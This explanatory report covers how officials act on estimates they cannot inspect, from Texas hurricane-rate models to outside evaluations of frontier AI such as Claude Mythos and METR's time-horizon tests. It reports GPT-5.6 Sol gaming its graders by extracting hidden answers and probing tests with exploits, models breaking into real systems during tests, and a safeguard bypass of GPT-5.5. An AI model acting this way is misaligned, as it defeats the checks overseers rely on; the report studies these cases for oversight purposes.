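# How regulators treat AI, health and risk estimates they cannot inspect

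## What is an estimate that officials cannot inspect?

A model-based estimate is a number that comes from a model or a structured test rather than from direct counting or measurement. Governments rely on such estimates for the deaths a pandemic caused, the losses a bank might take in a crash, the cost of future hurricanes and, in recent years, the abilities of AI systems. An estimate is opaque when the official who uses it cannot examine its data, code, test content or workings. The official must still make a decision, usually by a deadline.

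Cassie Brown, the Texas commissioner of insurance, faced such a decision in October 2024. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, which insures property on the coast, wanted to raise its premiums by 10%. Its actuaries had calculated that current rates were too low by 38% for homes and 45% for commercial property, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2024 Annual Rate Filing* (2024). Expected hurricane losses and the cost of handling the claims made up 43.2% of home premiums. The actuaries estimated the losses by combining 58 years of insurance losses, 173 years of storm records and the output of catastrophe models, which are programs that simulate storms and add up the damage to insured buildings.

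Catastrophe models are typically vendor models, which an outside company sells while keeping some of the workings secret. The association published every input it had chosen for the models, along with their output in enough detail for a reader to compare the results with the state's hurricane history. Brown's order does not mention any examination of the code.

Her staff left the hurricane models unchanged but used more favourable assumptions about reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy), future premiums and general expenses. The shortfall dropped to 26% for homes and 38% for commercial property, still far above the proposed 10%. Brown found that the filing met the actuarial requirements but still refused the increase, because she found it would be unjust and unfair given the hardship it would cause on the coast. Of 492 public comments, all but three opposed any increase.

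### Ways of checking a model

Inspection means examining how somebody made an estimate, including its data, code, assumptions and scoring rules. An inspector of a hurricane model would read the formula that turns wind speed into repair costs and ask where it came from. Local validation is narrower and means checking the output against data from the place or population where officials will use it. The Texas disclosure allowed local validation, since readers could compare modelled losses with Texas losses. Outcome testing means comparing a model's predictions with what happened, without inspecting the model.

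Officials can test a secret model against outcomes, but rare disasters provide few outcomes to test against. The Texas association has to hold enough funding for a loss so large that it has only a 1% chance of happening in any year. If a model estimates the size of that loss exactly and each year is independent, the chance of seeing no such loss in 58 years is 0.99^58, or about 56%. If the model is badly wrong and a loss of that size really has a 2% chance each year, the chance is still about 31%. Going 58 years without such a loss is therefore less than twice as likely if the model is right as if it is wrong in this way, which is weak evidence for a decision worth billions of dollars.

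### Three sources of opacity

Scholars classify the causes of opacity in several ways, usually starting from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which distinguishes corporate or state secrecy, the reader's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Dividing secrecy into two kinds helps regulators, because secrecy that protects a company's profits needs a different remedy from secrecy that protects a test or the public.

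In cases of commercial secrecy, someone could explain the model, but its owner doesn't want them to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as the simplest form of the problem. A statute or contract can solve it without changing the model, by letting a regulator, or someone she trusts, read the material in confidence.

Secrecy that protects a test is harder to address because publishing the test would make it useless, just as an exam stops measuring knowledge once the candidates have the questions. Publication can also do direct harm, as with a detailed account of how an AI system might help someone make a pathogen. A general transparency law would make matters worse in these cases. A short list of cleared readers can help, as can technology that runs a test without showing its content to the other side.

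The remaining reason officials cannot inspect an estimate is that the model is too complex for anyone to understand, including the people who built it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even full access to a large model's internals may not reveal why it gave a particular output. Neither a court order nor a security clearance solves this problem. An official can insist on a simpler model, which may be less accurate, or judge the complex one by what it does. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) describes using a simpler model as the main approach.

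Officials should be slow to accept that nobody can explain an estimate. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that whoever picks the algorithm also picks how opaque it is, that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that "nobody can explain it" is a convenient claim for someone who wants to avoid blame. This seems right for a credit score, where a short list of rules may do nearly as well. The argument is weaker for the largest AI models, which have no simple substitute, but their developers can still disclose which version they tested, how they tested it, and what they found.

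Sometimes a model can be explained, but the office lacks staff who can follow the explanation. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) sets out a scheme by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who regards this as a problem that governments and judges can solve by using experts. Passing a new disclosure law in response to a staffing shortage would be a waste.

### What an AI capability evaluation is

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. All three sources of opacity apply to it. Its abilities emerge in training instead of being written in one by one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that developers therefore do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes do not know even after testing.

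A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), now the AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term for techniques ranging from automated question sets to experts trying to break a model's safeguards. In one simple early example, its researchers analysed how a set of language models did on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

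If the 101 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 60% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, which is too small to explain the rise. But an official who cannot see the questions doesn't know whether they test textbook trivia or practical problems that would delay someone making a weapon. She also can't tell whether the newer models' training data included the answers.

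Anyone can get a score like this with black-box access, which is permission only to send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access is permission to examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the learned numbers) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a grey-box level in between.

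A third-party evaluation is a test run by an organisation other than the developer. An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims and practices as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true.

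### The chain from developer to regulator

Information about a frontier model typically goes from the developer to an outside evaluator, and from there may reach a regulator and the public. Some of it is lost at each step.

Evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI, a government evaluator, and Apollo Research, a private one, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model an evaluator tests may also differ from the one that goes on sale. In April 2026 AISI found a way to get round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so it had to take the company's word for the fix.

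The evaluator's contract determines what it may pass on. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

By early 2026 METR had better terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it internal models and non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company approved which of its secrets could be published. METR then published a joint report that the companies had no right to veto. But any of them could have quietly withdrawn before approving disclosures, and METR admitted that its need for good working relationships affected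 how hard it pushed back on redactions.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's staff had spent about 11 weeks with internal data and employee interviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but the public got the conclusion without much of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the speed-up will last. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal in its redaction statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

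Regulators also withhold information from the public. Brundage and colleagues propose that full audit reports go to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. AISI, which is not a regulator, publishes only a selection of its results. In the Texas chain, by contrast, the association posted its model output in the form it customarily receives from the modelling companies, so the public could read much of what Brown could. Most of the loss of information happened earlier, between those companies and everyone else.

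### Why developers and evaluators withhold

Developers talk first about trade secrets and theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, reports that companies worry about leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and intruders, including state-backed ones, who might exploit an evaluator's access. Anyone who steals a model's weights in effect has the product. Smaller leaks matter too. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator may be able to work out details such as a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

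Evaluators also keep secrets. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the problem to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. Previously, either the evaluator had to hand over its questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. In the pilot they describe, a sealed computing environment runs a Google model against confidential questions, so that Google never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. This is Google's account of its own system. If the system works as described, the developer and evaluator no longer have to disclose this material to each other, but an official who reads the score still cannot see the questions or the weights.

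Developers already withhold parts of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because describing how an attack might work could help an attacker, according to Brundage and colleagues. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar argument for the company's redactions. He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

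These reasons are serious, but an official cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether it protects the public, the share price or somebody's reputation. The reasons also apply more to publication than to confidential inspection. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks with measures that other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements.

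### Four responses

An official with an opaque estimate in front of her has four options, and she can combine them.

1. Refuse the estimate. This gives its owner a reason to open up, but the decision does not go away. Brown turned down the rate increase and not the estimate, and her refusal left in force rates that her own actuaries considered inadequate. Someone who throws out the number itself has to decide on some other basis, which may be worse.

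2. Test its outputs. She can compare predictions with local data or past events, or put her own questions to an AI model through black-box access. That requires outcomes to compare or a model to query. Some officials had no model to query in 2026, when they had to respond to Anthropic's Claude Mythos before they could test it.

3. Trust someone who has looked inside. The question then moves from the model to the person: what did she see, who pays her, and could she publish bad news? The answers are rarely clean. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it does receive model access and free usage from the companies.

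4. Build a rival estimate. For its 2026 funding the Texas association chose four commercial hurricane models. According to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Board Votes on 2026 Operating Budget* (2025), the models with the highest and lowest loss figures get a weight of 20% each and the two in the middle get 30% each. If the highest model's figure goes up by $1 billion, the blend goes up by only $200 million. The commissioner may also impose a different method. Averaging limits the damage that one bad model can do without anyone having to open it. It does much less about an error the models share, and models built on the same storm records may well share some.

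## How did officials respond to Claude Mythos before they could test it?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the company feared what criminals would do with the same ability. Quartz reported that Anthropic gave access to 12 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under this scheme, Project Glasswing, they would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Many of the officials responsible for the same risks had no access.

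### The warning to the banks

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. The officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, whose bank had access to the model, could not attend, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*.

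Officials based their alarm on Anthropic's own materials, according to *Fed, Treasury warn banks*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% were still unrepaired. The company had been talking to US officials, including those at the government's cybersecurity agency and its AI testing centre, but neither the Fed nor the Treasury could run the model.

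Anthropic had a good reason not to publish its evidence, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. It also stood to gain commercially from a reputation for powerful models, although keeping this one off the market presumably cost it sales. Officials could have checked part of the claim without the model, because companies can confirm whether flaws reported in their own products are real, and several of the largest software makers were launch partners.

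Officials did not need much confidence in Anthropic to justify warning banks. Suppose extra security work costs the banks C and saves them D if the threat is real. The work pays off on average if the probability of a real threat is greater than C/D. If the possible saving is 50 times the cost, a probability above 2% is enough. This calculation ignores that banks may take the next warning less seriously after a false alarm, but they need to repair their software anyway, so a false alarm would have wasted fairly little money.

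A week later the Treasury was still seeking access so it could look for vulnerabilities, Semafor reported. Relations between Anthropic and Washington were already bad because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's technology.

### What the UK institute found

The UK was in a better position because AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and had run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with older ones. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes AISI's job as finding out whether Mythos was a real step change, without judging Anthropic's motives.

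The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test skills one at a time, but a real attack on a company involves many steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

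Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office computing that came first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI also capped how much text the model could process in each attempt. Performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker with more money or patience might get better results than AISI did.

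Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often use. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, which a large bank presumably has.

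### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts is an observed rate of 30%, but the true rate could be very different. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of exactly *k* successes in ten is

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. The exact 95% interval comes from finding the values of *p* at which the observed result becomes surprising. If the true rate were about 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time. If it were about 65%, three or fewer would also occur about 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from roughly 7% to 65%.

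This would be a poor basis for pricing insurance against AI attacks, but it is less of a problem for a warning, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 7%, 30 independent tries give about an 89% chance of at least one success. At 65%, two tries give about 88%. The low rate makes the attack slower and more expensive, but an attacker who automates the work may not care much. The calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures. On a monitored network, defenders might shut the attacker out after the first failed attempt, which AISI's simulation did not account for.

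A single success would also have shown that a model could complete the attack, which no earlier result had done. An official who had seen ten failures in ten attempts could not have told the banks that they were safe, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate goes up to 31%.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if both versions had a true success rate of 45%.

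Results from many models are more persuasive. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than the faster trend predicted, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. GPT-5.5 also came close to Mythos soon after it, which supports the April warning that covered similar models as well as Mythos.

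### The Fed's wait for access

In June, Anthropic added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, but the Fed still had no access. On 15 July Kevin Warsh, who had succeeded Powell as chair, told the Senate that he had been asking for access to Mythos and other advanced models for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that the Fed had gone without access for at least three months, but could not establish whether it had got the model since.

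Warsh wanted the model mainly to find and repair weaknesses in the Fed's own systems and the banks', whereas AISI wanted to measure what the model could do. The Fed could rely on the measurement AISI had published by then, but it needed the model itself to find and repair flaws in its internal software, which AISI could not see. The delay therefore probably harmed the Fed's defences more than its understanding of the threat.

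In the meantime, the Fed relied on talking to banks. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, Fed vice chair Michelle Bowman called the April meeting extremely beneficial. She said that regulators would consider how to supervise such capabilities as they learned more, and that banks of all sizes were worried about access. Small banks without Mythos had received the same alarming news as JPMorgan but were less able to act on it.

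The US government made access harder to predict in June. On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for existing users, along with Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. A few days later an export control directive led the company to disable both. On 26 June the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 US companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls entirely at the end of the month.

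The directive could do much more harm than the April meeting, so it needed better evidence. A bank that acts on a mistaken warning still improves its security, but a foreign agency that loses access to a defensive tool gets nothing in return, whether or not the fears are correct. The directive initially barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, later said the government had been wrong to withhold the model from its closest intelligence allies.

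### The EU's negotiations

European officials spent the spring lobbying for access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, be allowed to test the new systems. Anthropic proposed access for ENISA late that month, but the two sides then argued for months about its type and scope, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The American restrictions complicated the talks. Even after Washington eased them, it was unclear whether foreign institutions could use Mythos.

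On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, three months after selected partners had received the same model and five months after Mythos was first announced. Until then the Commission could read what Anthropic and AISI published but had no test results of its own to compare. Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, which ENISA did not receive.

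OpenAI moved faster with its own flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA received about a week after launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. But ENISA had already spent months seeking access to OpenAI's models and had been using them since July. The models helped it find four flaws in the code of an EU project. The most serious, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, was in a program for tracking software vulnerabilities, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. The developers have fixed all four. ENISA and the EU's computer emergency team are now building a testing platform with the Commission's research centre, although it will still need models to test.

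Since 2 August the Commission has had the legal power to request access to models that pose systemic risks. But ENISA got access to Mythos through an agreement that began with an offer from Anthropic. The Commission described it as the result of "constructive engagement" with the company.

### The UK's exclusion and return

AISI had tested the original Mythos and, by August, Mythos 5. It did not get Mythos 5.1 before the September launch, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported that UK officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

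AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had told the institute nobody outside the United States had the model. tbreak reported that Anthropic's announcement also limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, and that the company said it was working with the US government to widen access.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic declined to comment. Politico relied on unnamed sources, but the official defended the request rather than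 denying it.

It makes some sense to repair your own systems before more people get a powerful hacking tool, but that is a less convincing reason to keep the model from AISI, which had tested earlier versions and published results that helped other governments understand them. It is also unclear how consistently Washington applied the policy. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which fits a US-first rule only if American testers had already finished.

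AISI had little power to object, because companies give it models voluntarily. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's report, points out that the request left the companies to either refuse a respected tester or annoy the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says AISI reportedly also had no access to the new models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September.

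The exclusion had ended by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. AISI and METR were among the organisations that tested the underlying model before the release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). By then, organisations could apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. On 1 December, EU digital ministers called for more international cooperation on keeping AI under control. Hungary had proposed going further by requiring independent evaluators inside the companies' laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

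### Were the fears overstated?

Some security specialists thought from the start that the alarm went too far. Rhidian Jowers of Airbus Protect, which sells security services, argued that every earlier wave of machine learning in security had brought great enthusiasm followed by disappointment. In *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), he urged security teams to look past the marketing to the operational burdens the model would create for them. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, thought the question was still open because AISI could not determine whether Mythos would be a meaningful threat to well-defended systems.

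The sceptics' best evidence was AISI's own list of caveats. Breaking into an undefended practice network does not show that a model can get past a bank's security staff. The sceptics could also point out that cyber capabilities had been improving quickly for some time, so Mythos might be a large advance within an existing trend. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that AI-enabled attacks are dangerous but argues that restricting models may draw money and attention away from repairing old systems.

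Anthropic's own conduct gave the doubters some support. In April it said that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, but it released Fable 5 less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. The company may have built better safeguards in the meantime, and it continued to restrict the version without them.

Evidence since then mostly supports the claim that Mythos is very good at finding flaws. Some participants in the early programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consulting firm Booz Allen said one analyst had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team several months. Both figures come from organisations that took part in Anthropic's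 programme, and many of the 129,000 flaws could be trivial.

Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also gave a favourable account. He told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1, and that successive rounds of work with Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". If other software makers have had the same experience, giving defenders a head start was a sensible policy.

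Mythos may be only slightly better than other models. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. The test is imperfect because a model may have read about published vulnerabilities in training. Still, the result suggests that restricting access to one model offers limited protection once other models, from the same company and its competitors, can do much of the same work.

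Some evidence comes from real systems as well as simulations. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic said in July its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Three in 141,000 is not a success rate, because the tests were not supposed to involve real organisations. The incidents show that models can break into some real systems, but a supervisor cannot infer from them how a major bank would fare.

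On balance, Bessent and Powell were right to warn the banks, and the sceptics were right that a simulated attack showed little about well-defended systems. Jowers's point about the burden on security teams has also held up. Anthropic now expects checking to become the bottleneck as models find more flaws, and advises organisations to assign more staff to checking and repairs. Anthropic has not published how many of the 129,000 flaws were serious or how many have been fixed, both of which a bank supervisor would want to know.

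## What does an outside AI evaluation show and hide?

Most officials who had to respond to Claude Mythos knew it only through published results such as AISI's. Before publishing a result, an evaluator picks the tasks, obtains a version of the model, sets the tools and time allowed, scores the answers, combines the scores and writes a report. A different choice at any of these steps can change the reported number, and a regulator usually sees only some of these choices.

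### From tasks to report

An evaluator starts by choosing tasks that stand in for a real danger. A regulator usually learns the name of the test and what it is supposed to measure, but not what the questions look like. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with new models in spring 2025 and found no example question from any of the chemical and biological tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, gave a result on 33 private questions about bioweapons, but readers could not tell whether they asked for facts or for a workable plan.

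The answer format can affect a test's results as much as the subject does. On a test of virology laboratory skills, OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models the harder task of identifying every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An official who saw only the two scores of 59% would have concluded that OpenAI's new model was no better at virology than its old one.

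The developer supplies one version of the model, but the regulator usually sees a product name that covers several versions, some with safeguards and some without. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a company that reports only tests with the safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it is, since users may later find a way round them.

The evaluator also decides what tools the model may use, how long it may work and how many times it may try. These conditions can change a score substantially, but Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports described them in full. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions and tested successive generations of models on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 when it could run code and 68 when it could not, because without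 code it used up its text allowance on repeated web searches. But models that the group tested in the spring generally did worse when they could run code, because they attempted huge calculations and ran out of time.

The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 13 of the 100 questions with one attempt at each and 44 with 20, though only 15% of those 2,000 attempts were correct. If it had a 15% chance on every question, 20 attempts would have solved about 96% of them (1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 0.96), so it must have been much better at some questions than others. A regulator should care more about the 44 when the danger is hacking, because a hacker can keep trying until an attack works, and more about the 15% when users cannot check the answers, because most of the answers will be wrong.

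The regulator usually sees a percentage correct, which hides the judgment involved in deciding what counts as correct. Evaluators often leave that judgment to another AI model. The overall score is also hard to interpret without a margin of error and something to compare it with. For the virology test, Google's report gave a margin of error but no human score, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports gave human scores but no margin of error.

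Finally, the evaluator writes its report, often after the developer has reviewed a draft. Most of these decisions affected METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but scoring had the largest effect.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled human would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

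P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its draft submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade its work. Scoring such attempts required judgement, so METR (2026) published the result under three scoring rules.

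| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | far outside the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

An official given only the 11.3-hour figure would have thought the model was roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Mythos. An official given only the 270-hour figure would have thought the model could complete half of all tasks that take a programmer nearly seven working weeks.

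A hypothetical law might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt at 11.3 hours but not at 71 or 270. A company that could choose the scoring rule could in effect choose whether the law applied to it. Asking for the confidence interval wouldn't solve the problem, because the interval around 11.3 hours has an upper bound of 40 hours, which is still not above the threshold. The interval covers uncertainty about the model's performance under METR's chosen scoring rule, but not uncertainty about which rule to use.

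The estimates differ so much partly because the longest tasks take about a day, so METR has to extrapolate the curve to estimate longer horizons. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.8. A horizon of 11.3 hours then implies that the model completes about 57% of eight-hour tasks, while a horizon of 270 hours implies about 94%. With 20 such tasks, that is about 11 successes compared with 19, so relabelling eight failures as successes could multiply the estimate by 24. METR's actual calculation uses all the tasks, not just the eight-hour ones, but it is sensitive in the same way.

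None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success overrates the model's programming, since copying a hidden answer takes different skills from working it out. Cheating is still evidence of the model's ability to get past checks, which should worry anyone who plans to leave it unsupervised. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

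METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement seems reasonable, but an official who accepts it is relying partly on the developer's own evidence.

Outsiders know about the three figures because METR published them, in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. METR says both sides understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR had accepted the same kind of review for its earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It won better terms for its joint risk report in early 2026, which the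 companies could not veto, but those terms did not apply to this evaluation. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Secret questions and wrong answers

A published test question can end up in a model's training data along with its answer. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the damage in a formula. The power of a question to tell leading models apart is

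d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of leading models, and *z* measures how predictable the question has become, from 0 for a completely fresh question to 1 for one that tells an evaluator nothing. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, cannot separate them. Publishing a question pushes *z* towards 1. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and checking them.

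Their formula leaves out the chance that the official answer is wrong. A question with a wrong official answer looks like a very hard question, because good models keep failing it. Suppose 10 questions out of 100 have wrong official answers that no model happens to give. These make up 10 of the 80 questions the best model fails when it scores 20%, but 10 of the 15 it fails when it scores 85%. As models improve, such errors account for a larger share of the failed questions, which are the ones evaluators most want to study.

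FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had many more errors than that. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, and Epoch kept all but a few unpublished. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026 Epoch announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The following month it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the share with errors as 42%.

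If a third of the official answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had earlier estimated that the models then available would solve at most about 70% of the problems, even with many more attempts. It also gave Epoch's original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty, far below what the 2026 review found. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the models' apparent limit.

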